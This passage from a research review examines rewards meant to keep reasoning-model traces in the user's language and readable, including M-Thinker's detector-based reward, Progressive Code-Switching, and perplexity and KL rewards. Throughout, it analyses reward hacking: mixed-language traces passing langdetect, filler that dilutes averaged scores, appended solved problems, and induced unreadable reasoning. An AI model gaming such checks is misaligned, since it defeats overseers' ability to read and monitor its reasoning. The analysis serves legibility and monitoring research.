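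A direct comparison would repeat DeepSeek's 7B experiment, with and without the reward, in many more languages. Wu and colleagues' results suggest a possible loss of accuracy that this comparison would detect but a comparison of two rewards would miss. On MGSM, polyGRPO averaged 75.9% over 11 languages, against 73.0% for a version in which every training output was in English. Both models ended up reasoning in English, so polyGRPO's advantage seems to come from having tried several languages during training. A strict language reward would suppress that exploration from the start, whichever language it favoured.

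### Harder problems break language consistency

A single model also drifts into English as the questions get harder. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, tested five reasoning models in eight languages on PolyMath, a mathematics benchmark with four difficulty levels. They did not train the models, but told each one to think and answer in the language of the question.

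R1-Distill-7B wrote 97.9% of its traces in Bengali on the easiest Bengali problems and 1.6% on the next level up. For Telugu, the share fell from 99.2% to 11.7%. The Russian share declined slowly, from 97.1% at the lowest level to 86.7% at the highest, and the Chinese share was comparatively stable. Shafique and Marchisio call a fall of 30 points or more between neighbouring levels a breakdown, and R1-Distill-7B had breakdowns in five of the eight languages. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had none, but its consistency was already low on the easiest problems, where it wrote none of its Arabic traces in Arabic.

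Accuracy sometimes rose when the model stopped reasoning in the chosen language. On Telugu questions, R1-Distill-7B got 22.9% of the easiest problems right and 41.9% of the harder ones, where it mostly stopped reasoning in Telugu. On Swahili questions, its accuracy rose from 4.5% on the easiest problems to 35.7% on the harder ones. The easiest level resembles the word problems in MGSM, so the harder questions may also depend less on understanding a story in Swahili. But changes this large suggest that reasoning in the weaker language lowered the model's accuracy.

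A gated language reward has trouble with hard problems. Under the reward that Dobler and colleagues used, a well-formatted correct answer earns 2 in the native language and 1.5 in English, so native reasoning earns more on average only if it is more than three-quarters as accurate as English reasoning. When Qi and colleagues used prompts to force the reasoning language, all six models kept more than three-quarters of their accuracy on MGSM but less than three-quarters on AIME. At those rates, the reward would favour the native language on easy problems and English on hard ones.

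The training schedule in *GRPO Beyond English* may have hidden this effect. Each kind of task started at its easiest setting and became harder only after the policy solved more than 70% of its last 32 attempts, so most of the training took place on problems the model could solve. The 94.9% figure for native reasoning is an average over all the benchmarks, so lapses from native reasoning could still be concentrated on the hardest questions.

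### Why the reported costs differ

How much accuracy a model loses depends a good deal on how much training it gets. Prompting and constrained decoding force a language without giving the model a chance to adapt. A few hundred training examples teach it which language to write in but apparently not how to solve problems in that language. With 256,000 scored outputs, a model can learn which ways of reasoning in Bengali lead to correct answers.

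Practice in a language does not fully explain the accuracy loss, however. Dobler and colleagues cite an earlier GRPO study that found losses of up to 10 points from native-language rewards in Chinese or German, both high-resource languages. That study covered only two base models and used prompts that forced the language. A forced opening can start a model on reasoning it would rarely produce on its own, and training with the reward then has to make that reasoning effective. The 2.5% rule in *GRPO Beyond English* instead selected models that already reasoned in the target language some of the time. That selection partly explains the paper's smaller losses, which are weak evidence about a model that always reasons in English.

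The effect of language resources is clearer, since Telugu, Bengali and Swahili score worst or close to it in most of these comparisons, whatever the method. A model has seen less text in these languages, so it has fewer ways of expressing a step of reasoning. The same content can also take more tokens, so its traces may run up against the length limit that every study sets. Wu and colleagues saw a more extreme failure in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose average MGSM score fell from 51.0% to 15.2% when they raised the number of outputs per question from five to ten. The model also began to produce garbled text. They attribute this to too much exposure to low-resource languages, but that explanation is incomplete, because the score was 39.9% with 16 outputs, which they explain by duplicate samples.

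The evidence on model size is mixed. Qi and colleagues conclude that the accuracy loss shrinks as models grow. On AIME, the two 32B models lost about a third of their accuracy, while the smaller ones lost roughly half. On GPQA, though, Skywork-OR1-32B lost 26% of its accuracy and the 7B version only 12%. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, assigning a language to all five outputs lowered the 3B model's MGSM average from 64.7% to 59.3%, but the 7B model's only from 75.9% to 75.6%. All the models that Dobler and colleagues trained had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their results are weak evidence about a model the size of R1.

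## Text that passes a language detector but cannot be read

Most of the consistency figures so far came from language detectors, and in several studies the detector that measured the result had apparently also supplied the reward. M-Thinker is a model from October 2025 whose developers reported that more than 99% of its outputs were in the language of the question. When a rival team repeated the training in 2026, it found a trace that jumbled Thai, English and Chinese and that the detector had labelled as Thai.

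### M-Thinker's two rewards

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, tried to train a model to reason as well in the user's language as in English. They started from the 1.5B and 7B versions of R1-Distill and used math questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. They first fine-tuned the models briefly on worked examples in those languages, then trained them with GRPO and two special rewards.

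The language-consistency reward uses langdetect, a free program that lists the languages it finds in a text, to check the trace and the final answer. Each passes only if langdetect lists exactly one language and it is the language of the question.

The other reward is for agreement with English reasoning. For each training question, the model also solved the English version, and the team kept one correct English trace as a reference. The team used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, as the judge and told it to pick out the key intermediate results in the English trace, such as equations and calculated values, and find what share had a mathematical equivalent in the other trace.

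| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Bad format, or the trace or answer fails the language check | −1 |
| Passes, wrong answer | 0 |
| Passes, correct answer | 1 + agreement score (between 1 and 2) |

A correct solution in English therefore earns less than a wrong one in Thai. Under the gated reward that Dobler and colleagues used, English could still earn more if it was accurate enough, but here it never can, however much accuracy the model loses by switching from English.

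### What each reward contributed

The team removed the rewards one at a time from the 1.5B model's training. The figures are averages over the five training languages, measured after the first of two rounds of reinforcement learning. They come from MMATH, a benchmark of 374 mathematics problems of mixed difficulty.

| Rewards used | Consistent (%) | Correct (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and agreement | 99.19 | 35.59 | 35.39 |
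| Language only | 99.16 | 31.72 | 31.68 |
| Agreement only | 0.00 | 50.22 | 0.00 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 49.99 | 0.00 |

Without the language reward, the model answered every question in English, although 23.7% of its outputs had been language-consistent after fine-tuning. The language reward fixed this but lowered accuracy by about 18 points, and the agreement reward recovered about four of those points. The recovery depended on a good judge. When the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, 31.69% of answers were both correct and consistent, no better than without the agreement reward.

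Zhang and colleagues say that their method almost overcomes the trade-off between language and accuracy, because after the second round M-Thinker was more accurate in the user's language than the original model had been in any language. That comparison favors their method, since the original model had none of the extra training. The run with neither reward is a better baseline, and it reached 50.0% after one round, while M-Thinker reached 42.7% after two.

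The team also tried a milder reward, a recipe from Mistral that gives 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for consistency. The 1.5B model still ended at 0% consistency in all five languages, including French, where about half of its outputs had been consistent before. The 7B model reached 99.5% in French and 0% in Korean.

The 99.19% in the table is the share of outputs that would have avoided the −1 penalty, because the paper defines its consistency metric by the same equation that decides the penalty. The team also tested a checkpoint every five steps between steps 320 and 435 and kept the best, which gave the score another way to influence the result. In the peer-reviewed version, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) add a third starting model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, but keep the rewards and the metric.

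In the ablations, the agreement reward may have pulled the model towards its English trace in languages where no penalty applied. Arabic was not a training language, so no penalty applied to it. With the language reward alone, 73.9% of Arabic outputs passed the detector. Adding the agreement reward cut that to 33.3%, and the second round cut it to 11.0%. However, the other untrained languages hardly changed, and this was a single run of a small model.

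### The Thai trace

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, retrained M-Thinker from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base as a baseline for their own method. In one example, they asked the retrained model in Thai for the probability that a randomly chosen odd positive integer below 2010 has a reciprocal with a terminating decimal. The model had to answer with the sum of the probability's numerator and denominator.

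A reciprocal terminates only when the number has no prime factors other than 2 and 5. An odd number must therefore be a power of 5, which leaves 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 out of 1,005 candidates. The probability is 1/201, and the sum is 202.

M-Thinker got 202. Its trace begins by copying the whole question in Thai. To count the odd numbers, it uses the Korean for "first term", the Thai for "last", and the Chinese for "difference" and "quantity" in one line. English words such as "reciprocal" and "factors" appear inside Thai sentences, and one word starts in Thai script and ends in "ation". Much of the Thai consists of connecting words and phrases repeated from the question. A reader would need to know Thai, Korean, Chinese and English to follow the argument.

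When Wang and colleagues ran langdetect on this trace, it returned only Thai, with a probability of 0.9999995, so the trace passes under M-Thinker's rule.

### How the detector arrives at Thai

The code in Debian's *detector.py* computes how probable each language is, assuming the whole text is in a single language. The 0.9999995 is therefore the probability of Thai under that assumption, not the share of the text that is in Thai.

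The program keeps only the first 10,000 characters. If these contain fewer than half as many Latin letters as non-Latin characters, it deletes all the Latin letters. This is sensible for a Thai web page with a few English brand names, but it can erase a great deal of English from a mixed reasoning trace. Chinese characters count as non-Latin, so they make the deletion more likely. For example, a trace with 1,000 Thai characters and 600 English letters would keep its English, because 600 is more than half of 1,000. If the trace also had 400 Chinese characters, the program would delete the English, because 600 is less than half of 1,400.

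The program draws short character sequences at random from the remaining text. It starts with all languages equally likely, and each draw raises the probability of the languages in which that sequence is common. It stops when one language's probability passes 0.99999, or after about 1,000 draws. Thai letters are very strong evidence for Thai because hardly any other language uses them, so a mostly Thai text usually reaches that threshold quickly. The program repeats this process seven times, averages the results and lists every language with an average above 0.1.

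The test can reject mixed text. If one of the seven repetitions had settled on Chinese, Chinese would have averaged about 0.14, langdetect would have listed two languages, and the trace would have earned −1. But a trace passes with just enough Thai for all seven repetitions to settle on Thai, which is far less than a Thai reader needs to understand it.

French and Portuguese use the Latin alphabet, so the detector should not delete English words from text in those languages. It still assumes that a text is in one language, though, and can label a French trace as French even when a minority of its sentences are English. In every language, it processes only the first 10,000 characters by default. In the original training, Zhang and colleagues allowed sequences of up to 16,384 tokens in the first round and 24,000 in the second, so unless they changed that default, the detector never processed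 the later part of a long trace.

### Why the rewards favour mixed text

The agreement reward is given for matching intermediate results. An equation or value matches regardless of the language around it, so reasoning in fragments doesn't reduce this reward. R1-Distill and Qwen3 are also strongest in English and Chinese, so the easiest way for them to reproduce the English solution is to write something close to it. The language penalty rules out only text that langdetect recognises as English.

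Suppose a fully Thai trace and a mixed trace both reach the right answer, but the Thai trace matches 60% of the English results and the mixed trace matches 95%. They earn 1.6 and 1.95. The detector labels both as Thai, so the language reward is the same for both, and the rest of the reward favours the mixed trace. An entirely English trace would earn −1. Over many training steps, the policy should drift towards using as little Thai as will still pass the detector.

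Wang and colleagues blame the combination of the agreement reward and the whole-trace detector, and report that such a detector was "largely effective" in a baseline without the agreement reward. The explanation is plausible, but they never trained M-Thinker without that reward, and their own figures suggest the detector was less effective in the baseline than they report. In French, the 4B version of the baseline got 29.3% of MMATH problems right, but only 14.6% both right and in French by the stricter measure described below. A whole-trace detector evidently leaves room for mixing even without a reward for agreement with English. Rewarding correctness alone may encourage some mixing, since Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell 5.6 points when they blocked it.

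### Scoring every line

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, Progressive Code-Switching or PCS, replaces the single label for the trace with one label per line. They treat each line as a reasoning step, strip out mathematical content, and run langdetect on what is left. The step-level score is

step-level consistency = (lines in the target language) / (lines in any natural language)

The denominator excludes lines that contain only formulas, because they belong to no language. A trace with six Thai lines, one English line and three formula-only lines scores 6/7, or about 86%. Without that exclusion it would score 60%, and the policy would lose reward for doing algebra.

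Scoring smaller units does not always make a detector more accurate. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), which trained no model on these scores, found that compliance with the requested language was consistently lower when measured by token than by sentence. It attributes the gap to borrowed words and the difficulty of identifying a language from a single token. Lines have a similar but weaker problem. According to langdetect's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, the program can return different results on repeated runs if a text is too short or ambiguous, unless the user fixes its random seed.

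PCS introduces the target language gradually. The team took correct English traces, translated 30% of the lines with a small translation model, and fine-tuned the base model on the mixture along with ordinary English examples. Reinforcement learning then applied these rewards:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, and the step-level score meets the threshold | 1.1 |
| Correct, but the score is below the threshold | 1 |
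| Wrong, but well formatted and without heavy repetition | 0.1 |
| Badly formatted or repetitive | 0 |

The threshold starts at 10%. Every 40 steps, the team checks whether at least 90% of the correct, well-formatted outputs meet it, and if so raises it by 10 points, up to a limit of 95%. Reaching the limit takes at least 360 of the 600 training steps. After that, reasoning in Thai earns a higher average reward than reasoning in English only if it is more than 90% as accurate. A correct answer therefore always matters far more than the language, whereas M-Thinker's rewards put the language first.

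To test the gradual schedule, Wang and colleagues replaced it with a bonus proportional to the step-level score. Consistency rose quickly, but accuracy was lower than with PCS at every point in training. They also had to reset the reference model to the current policy whenever the KL loss passed 0.2, because the KL penalty would otherwise have held the model in English. A run without the resets and the penalty performed much worse.

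### Accuracy and consistency together

With Qwen3-4B-Base on the French MMATH problems, M-Thinker answered 36.5% correctly and PCS 36.0%. When Wang and colleagues counted only the correct answers whose traces scored at least 90% on step-level consistency, M-Thinker fell to 10.1% and PCS to 35.1%. Nearly three-quarters of M-Thinker's correct French answers therefore had traces with more than a tenth of their lines in another language.

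The 8B model gives the clearest view of what the language reward costs in accuracy.

| MMATH accuracy, Qwen3-8B-Base (%) | French | Portuguese | Japanese | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language reward | 41.6 | 39.5 | 40.3 | 38.8 | 39.9 |
| Whole-trace language reward | 35.0 | 35.1 | 30.9 | 28.1 | 29.8 |
| M-Thinker | 41.6 | 41.2 | 36.6 | 37.7 | 36.8 |
| PCS | 42.6 | 39.2 | 38.1 | 33.8 | 37.6 |

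The runs in the top two rows started from the same fine-tuned model, so the average loss of about eight points is a fair estimate of that reward's effect. This is well above the gap of 1.3 to 4.1 points that Dobler and colleagues found between native and English reasoning. PCS lost less than two points on average, but it also started from different fine-tuning data, so the reward may not be the only reason for the smaller loss.

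M-Thinker is slightly more accurate than PCS on average here, but fewer of its answers are both correct and language-consistent (34.0% against 37.1%). That ranking depends on the share of a trace's lines that must be in the target language. At 80%, M-Thinker leads by 38.2% to 37.9%. At 95%, it drops to 22.9% and PCS to 34.3%.

PCS may have changed the wording more than the underlying computation. Wang and colleagues compared the models' internal activations with those for English. In the middle layers, PCS was about as close to English as the model trained without a language reward, which reasoned in English. In the upper layers, which earlier research links to word choice, PCS was the furthest from English of the models compared.

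### Whether the line score could be gamed

The step-level measure exposed flaws in M-Thinker because M-Thinker was trained on a different score. Wang and colleagues trained PCS on the step-level score and then used the same score to show that it was consistent, which favors PCS over every baseline in the comparison. PCS's 95 to 99% is therefore open to the same objection as M-Thinker's 99%.

Wang and colleagues recognise that, because every line counts the same, a policy could cheat by putting its English reasoning into one very long line and surrounding it with short Thai ones. At the final threshold of 95%, a trace can contain one English line of any length for every 19 in Thai. They measured the longest line in each MMATH response and found that those of PCS were longer than M-Thinker's in every language, for example 223 tokens against 145 in French. Langdetect assigned at least 96.7%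 of these lines to the target language, and DeepSeek-V3, which had played no part in the reward, found mixed languages in 0.7% to 1.6%. They conclude that PCS does not hide English in long lines.

The DeepSeek-V3 check is the best evidence for PCS because it is the only one that does not depend on langdetect. But it covers only the longest line of each response, and no such check is reported for M-Thinker's traces, so it is unclear how reliably DeepSeek-V3 would have flagged text like the Thai example. Language mixing within ordinary lines is the more likely problem. Langdetect labels lines the same way it labels whole traces, so a Thai line containing Chinese and English words can count as Thai. M-Thinker's Thai traces from the 4B model scored 81.8% on the step-level measure, which is hard to reconcile with the published example unless that example is unusually bad or the measure is lenient.

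English text can also go undetected inside formulas. M-Thinker's Thai trace contains a fraction with the English words "number of favorable" on top and "total number" below. A filter that strips out mathematical content could remove those words before the detector runs. Filler could also raise the score, since each added Thai line reduces the share of English. The repetition check catches a long line that appears 20 times, but not varied filler, which judge models can also reward.

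The evidence against M-Thinker is incomplete. Its competitors ran the reproduction, using different base models and limiting each response to 4,096 tokens. Developers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. The competitors published only one full trace from the reproduction and did not report its score on M-Thinker's original metric. Zhang and colleagues' own models may mix languages less. Neither team asked Thai speakers to read the traces.

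## Rewards for low perplexity and closeness to ordinary text

A language detector checks only which language a trace is in, so it can pass text that no speaker of that language could follow. Researchers use perplexity or KL divergence to compare the trace with what an ordinary language model would write. This seems like a stricter test, because such a model should assign low probability to nearly every word in a jumble of Thai, Korean and English.

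### What the two measures compute

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprise of a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of one half carries 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 carries 4.6. Perplexity averages the surprise over a text of n tokens and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log q(token | all earlier tokens) )

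Here q is the reference model. A perplexity of 7.4 means that the reference model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) uses perplexity as a diagnostic, with the fine-tuned starting model as the fixed reference, and treats a change in the score as a change in the policy's style.

KL divergence compares two whole distributions, P and Q:

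D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical, and it generally differs from D(Q‖P). The penalty in GRPO is D(policy‖reference), scaled by a coefficient β. The divergence equals the average surprisal (negative log-probability) of the policy's text under the reference model, minus the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its output is.

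In practice, the entropy term strongly affects which policy training favours. Suppose that at one point in a solution the reference model gives "so" a probability of 50%, "thus" 30% and "hence" 20%. A policy that copies these proportions has an average surprise of 1.03 nats, while one that always writes "so" has 0.69. A reward for low perplexity therefore favours always writing "so". The KL penalty favours copying the proportions, which gives a divergence of zero, compared with 0.69 for always writing "so". Fully optimised, a perplexity reward produces the single most predictable text, while a KL penalty leads back to the reference model.

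### Predictable traces and predictable answers

Several recent methods use perplexity as a reward, but most of them reward something other than readability. *NOVER* (2025) is a training method for tasks where no program can check the answer. The policy writes a trace, and a slowly updated copy of the policy then computes how probable the known correct answer would be after that trace. The score is

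exp( −Σ log q(answer token | question, trace, earlier answer tokens) / (answer length × N) )

where N is 1 + log(trace length), with a minimum of 1. GRPO then rewards the traces with the lowest scores in each group. The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, so the wording of the trace matters only through its effect on the answer. A string of private symbols that made the correct answer certain would earn the top reward. The model computing the score is also a copy of the policy, so it would probably understand any code that the policy had developed.

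In the *NOVER* experiments, when the reward contained only the perplexity term and a format check, some runs produced overlong, garbled traces with broken formatting. In others, the model almost stopped reasoning and wrote little more than a keyword for the question's subject. *NOVER* attributes these failures to a mismatch between the policy and the model that scores it. The factor N may have contributed to the overlong traces, because a longer trace gets a better score even if it makes the answer no more probable. With regular updates to the scoring copy and an extra reward for short, effective traces, training ran for more than 200,000 steps without the traces ballooning or collapsing. The paper does not measure whether the traces were easy to follow.

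*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to creative writing. One part of its reward ranks each output by how probable it makes a reference response. The other counts the steps that both contain a word such as "wait" or "but" and make that response more probable. Neither part scores the trace for being predictable.

To build fine-tuning examples, Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write several possible continuations after each "wait" or "but", and kept the one that gave the whole text the lowest perplexity. This favours predictable traces, but through data selection rather than a reward. When a judge model chose the continuations instead, the fine-tuned model's score fell on three of four writing benchmarks, for example from 71.9 to 65.8 on Creative Writing V3, and rose slightly on the fourth. Choosing predictable text evidently didn't hurt the writing. But picking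 the best of several continuations is far weaker optimisation than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, and the benchmarks graded the final writing rather than the traces.

### The closest direct tests

No published experiment appears to have rewarded reasoning traces for low perplexity under a fixed reference model and then tested whether people or other models could read them more easily. The closest precedent comes from machine translation. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied models that passed a message through an intermediate language and were rewarded only for successful communication. The intermediate text, which played much the same role as a reasoning trace, drifted away from natural language.

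Adding the log-probability of the intermediate text under a language model to the reward reduced the drift somewhat, but the text still lost its original meaning. The policy also overused common grammatical words, which made its vocabulary more concentrated than that of real language. The always-"so" policy is a small-scale example of the same problem. The 2019 models were much weaker than current ones, and the task was translation, but the result suggests that a fluency reward can improve sentences without preserving their meaning.

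More recent evidence comes from methods that reward a model's confidence in its own text. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced one called Intuitor, whose only reward is self-certainty. *Two is better than one* (2026) gives the formula for a text of T tokens:

self-certainty = (1/T) × Σ D( uniform distribution ‖ the model's next-token distribution )

Self-certainty is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. It depends on the whole distribution, while perplexity depends on the token that the policy wrote, so the two are not interchangeable. They are still similar, because a confident model usually writes the token it expects, which makes its text predictable. Both scores are also averages over the length of the text.

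### Diluting an average

A policy can lower the average surprise of a trace without changing the difficult reasoning in it. Suppose a trace has 100 tokens of difficult reasoning with an average surprise of 2.0 nats. If the policy adds stock phrases ("Let me think about this step by step", "This makes sense"), which average 0.2 nats because the reference model assigns them high probability, the average for the whole trace falls.

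| Trace | Total surprise (nats) | Average per token (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard tokens | 200 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Same, plus 100 stock tokens | 220 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Same, plus 400 stock tokens | 280 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

The 100 hard tokens are identical in every row, so a reader who could not follow them still can't, and must also read up to 400 more.

Adding high-scoring filler raises any score that is a share or an average. A trace with 80 Thai words and 20 foreign ones is 80% Thai. Adding 100 stock Thai words makes it 90% Thai, and adding 400 instead makes it 96% Thai, though all 20 foreign words remain. DeepSeek's language reward and the line-by-line score in Progressive Code-Switching both have this weakness.

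*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports a case of dilution. In one version of the training, the fixed starting model computed the self-certainty score. Around the 100th update, the policy learned to append an already solved problem to its answers. Solved problems are easy to predict, so adding one raised the average score without improving the answer to the real question.

Penalising total surprise instead of the average would remove the incentive to pad, because the stock phrases in the table add 20 or 80 nats. But it would reward omissions, since deleting half of the hard reasoning would lower the total by 100 nats. Another option is to average only the most surprising tokens. In the example, the 100 most surprising tokens average 2.0 nats however much stock text surrounds them. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) uses a related method for self-certainty,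 sorting the token scores and averaging only a chosen band of them. The method is meant to improve accuracy rather than readability, and a policy could still raise such a score by dropping the surprising step.

### Short, repetitive text

Researchers have known for years that the most probable text is often bad. A model that always picks the most probable words tends to fall into loops, because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. Human writing is less predictable, since people usually avoid stating what the reader already expects. This is a problem for any reward based on predictability, because the highest scores go to text far more predictable than ordinary prose.

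Training on confidence rewards has since produced this kind of text. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared several such rewards with standard GRPO on programming problems.

| | Step 10 | Step 100, confidence rewards | Step 100, standard GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
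| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

The responses shrank by about seven-eighths in 90 steps and became at least 17 times as repetitive. The paper attributes this to short responses earning higher certainty scores however hard the problem is. *Two is better than one* reports a similar collapse, to templates of about 100 tokens. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, two small models' accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell to zero while their self-certainty kept rising.

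These results conflict with *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, which found that training stayed stable if the evolving policy, rather than the fixed starting model, computed the score. *Two is better than one* also used the evolving policy, but its training still collapsed. The earlier paper's runs may have been too short to show the problem, or differences in models and settings may explain the conflicting results.

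None of these rewards included a term for correct answers. Such a term would stop a policy from abandoning the task altogether, but it would give less protection on questions the policy always gets right, because GRPO trains only on the predictability score for those questions.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* found that outcome-based training can lower perplexity even without a perplexity reward. In the same runs, the varied solutions that the starting model had written became less likely, whether right or wrong. A fall in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a perplexity reward has worked, and a fair test needs a matching run without the reward and a measure of readability other than perplexity.

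### Rewarding divergence

A KL penalty should discourage repetition because it includes an entropy term. In January 2026 a team from SPAR, a mentored AI safety research programme, published *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*. The team used GRPO to train 1.5B and 7B models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mainly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They tested KL coefficients of ±0.001, ±0.01, ±0.05 and ±0.1. A negative coefficient rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model, which the team hoped might produce useful but unreadable reasoning.

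Rewarding low perplexity mostly produced junk. The models often kept their high accuracy and wrote out the solution in clear English, then added long strings of meaningless tokens. One trace ended with an exclamation mark and a dollar sign repeated hundreds of times. Another repeated the boxed answer, 26, many times. When the researchers asked that model what the repetition meant, it restated the problem, which was about marbles, and its solution.

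The team's explanation is that the policy diverged in the easiest way available. Changing the reasoning would risk a wrong answer, but text after the answer doesn't affect correctness, so the policy could earn the divergence reward there. By the same reasoning, a policy might exploit a reward for closeness to ordinary text. If the score is an average over tokens, the easiest way to raise it is to add ordinary text wherever that does no harm, as Intuitor's policy did when it appended a solved problem.

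Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, had a large effect. At a low temperature of 0.3, models trained with negative coefficients such as −0.05 often remained fully readable after two passes through the data, because the model rarely writes nonsense at that temperature and GRPO has little of it to reinforce. At a temperature of 1.5 with a small bonus for randomness, nonsense tokens spread through the reasoning even without a reward for divergence, while accuracy held steady or rose. Some coherent reasoning survived between the nonsense tokens, and the models seemed to have learned to ignore the nonsense. At 1.3, the nonsense tokens almost disappeared.

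These experiments provide less evidence about the positive coefficients, which correspond to the normal penalty. The team reports that models did slightly better on GSM8K when the KL term was included in the reward as well as the training loss. In other experiments, the team used a judge model to grade readability from 0 to 100, but it reports no such scores for the KL runs, so the only evidence about their readability is the printed traces. The results don't show whether a stronger penalty makes traces easier to read.

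The choice of task may also explain why the distilled models developed no useful private language, either here or in the team's tests of length budgets. They could already solve most grade-school problems in plain English, so they had little to gain from a new way of reasoning.

### A theorem about the cost of limiting drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that the need for new ways of reasoning is what causes drift, and that no limit on drift can be free. If they are right, a KL penalty strong enough to keep traces readable must also lower performance. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for outcome-based reinforcement learning.)

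They define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model, averaged over prompts:

drift(policy) = average over prompts of D( human distribution ‖ policy )

Both distributions cover the reasoning trace and the answer together. The human distribution is an ideal that nobody can compute, but the proofs assume only that it exists and gives every possible text at least a tiny probability.

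Sullivan and Koller first prove that outcome-based training allows unlimited drift. The proof builds a series of policies that put more and more weight on the trace a person would be least likely to write, followed by the correct answer. The reward never falls, because it depends only on the answer. A second theorem shows that drift is bounded under fine-tuning on example solutions, since a model that drifted too far would fit the examples worse than the model it started from. Neither theorem implies that drift will happen in practice, as they acknowledge.

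By Theorem 3, for any cap on drift, there is a looser cap under which the best attainable reward is higher. The proof uses the perfect policy, which always gives the correct answer. Its drift is infinite because it assigns zero probability to the wrong answers people sometimes give. Mixing a little of it into the best policy under the cap produces a policy with higher reward and finite drift. Because no policy under the cap can earn more than the best one, the mixture's drift must exceed the cap.

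The proof is correct, but the drift in it need not involve the trace at all. The total splits into two parts, the drift in the traces and the drift in the answers that follow them. Suppose that people get a problem right 60% of the time whatever trace they write. A policy writes exactly the traces that people write, but errs only 1% of the time. Its drift is

0.6 × log(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.01) ≈ 1.2 nats

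All of this comes from the answers, since the reasoning traces stay perfectly human. Each further tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 0.9 nats, without limit. A useful comparison is a policy that imitates people half the time and writes gibberish the other half.

| Policy | Readable traces | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Human traces, wrong 1% of the time | 100% | 1.2 |
| Human traces, wrong 0.1% of the time | 100% | 2.1 |
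| Human traces and answers half the time, gibberish otherwise | 50% | 0.7 |
| Human traces and answers a tenth of the time, gibberish otherwise | 10% | 2.3 |

By this definition, the policy that writes gibberish in half of its traces has drifted less than the one that writes only human traces and makes few mistakes. The definition measures how much human behaviour the policy no longer reproduces, and that behaviour includes mistakes.

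Theorem 3 depends on the direction of the KL divergence and does not carry over to the kind of penalty that developers use. GRPO's penalty is D(policy‖reference), which does not become infinite when the policy stops making mistakes. If the reference is human language and people get a problem right 60% of the time, a policy that wrote only what people write when they get it right would have a perfect score and a divergence of log(1/0.6), or about 0.51 nats. A cap of 0.51 would then not reduce reward. A tight cap would still rule out a perfect policy on very hard problems. If people succeed one time in a million, the policy's divergence would have to be at least about 13.8 nats.

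Sullivan and Koller anticipate the objection about answers, and reply that changing the answers while keeping the traces "still undeniably constitutes language drift." Their example is a problem that people usually get wrong. If a model writes the usual human reasoning, which leads to a wrong answer, and then gives the right answer, they argue that it must be using the words with a different meaning. This is a fair point about monitoring, because such a trace would mislead its readers. But the model could instead write the rare reasoning that leads to the right answer. A clear English proof that no person has yet found would count as extreme drift by their definition, yet be perfectly readable. The theorem doesn't separate these cases, so it cannot support the paper's conclusion that monitorability can't be improved without harming performance at the frontier.

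They acknowledge that they haven't tested Theorem 3 experimentally and say they plan to. They also leave open how steeply the attainable reward rises with drift, and concede that for some tasks very little drift may be enough for a practically acceptable reward. They cite DeepSeek's language reward as evidence that limiting drift lowers performance, though DeepSeek's own ablation showed only a slight loss in coding performance.

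### Drift on unfamiliar tasks

Their experiments test a different idea, that drift appears when a model has to learn something new and not when training only brings out what it can already do. They trained three small base models on GSM8K in two ways, by fine-tuning on worked human solutions and by outcome-based reinforcement learning, with five random seeds for each. Since they could not compute drift directly, they measured how well other models could follow the traces. They cut each trace at ten points, hid the question, and asked three small chat models to guess the answer the trace was heading towards. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's own answer, correct or not.

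| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training* | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Legibility gap, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility gap, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility gap, sibling models as readers | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

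*The untrained models kept inventing new questions after answering, so this row gives credit if either their first or their last answer was correct.

The legibility gap sums up the difference across all the cut points. A negative gap means that the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning. The gap was negative for Llama and Gemma, which could hardly solve the problems at first, and almost zero for Qwen. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two-thirds of Qwen's gain came from learning to stop after its answer.

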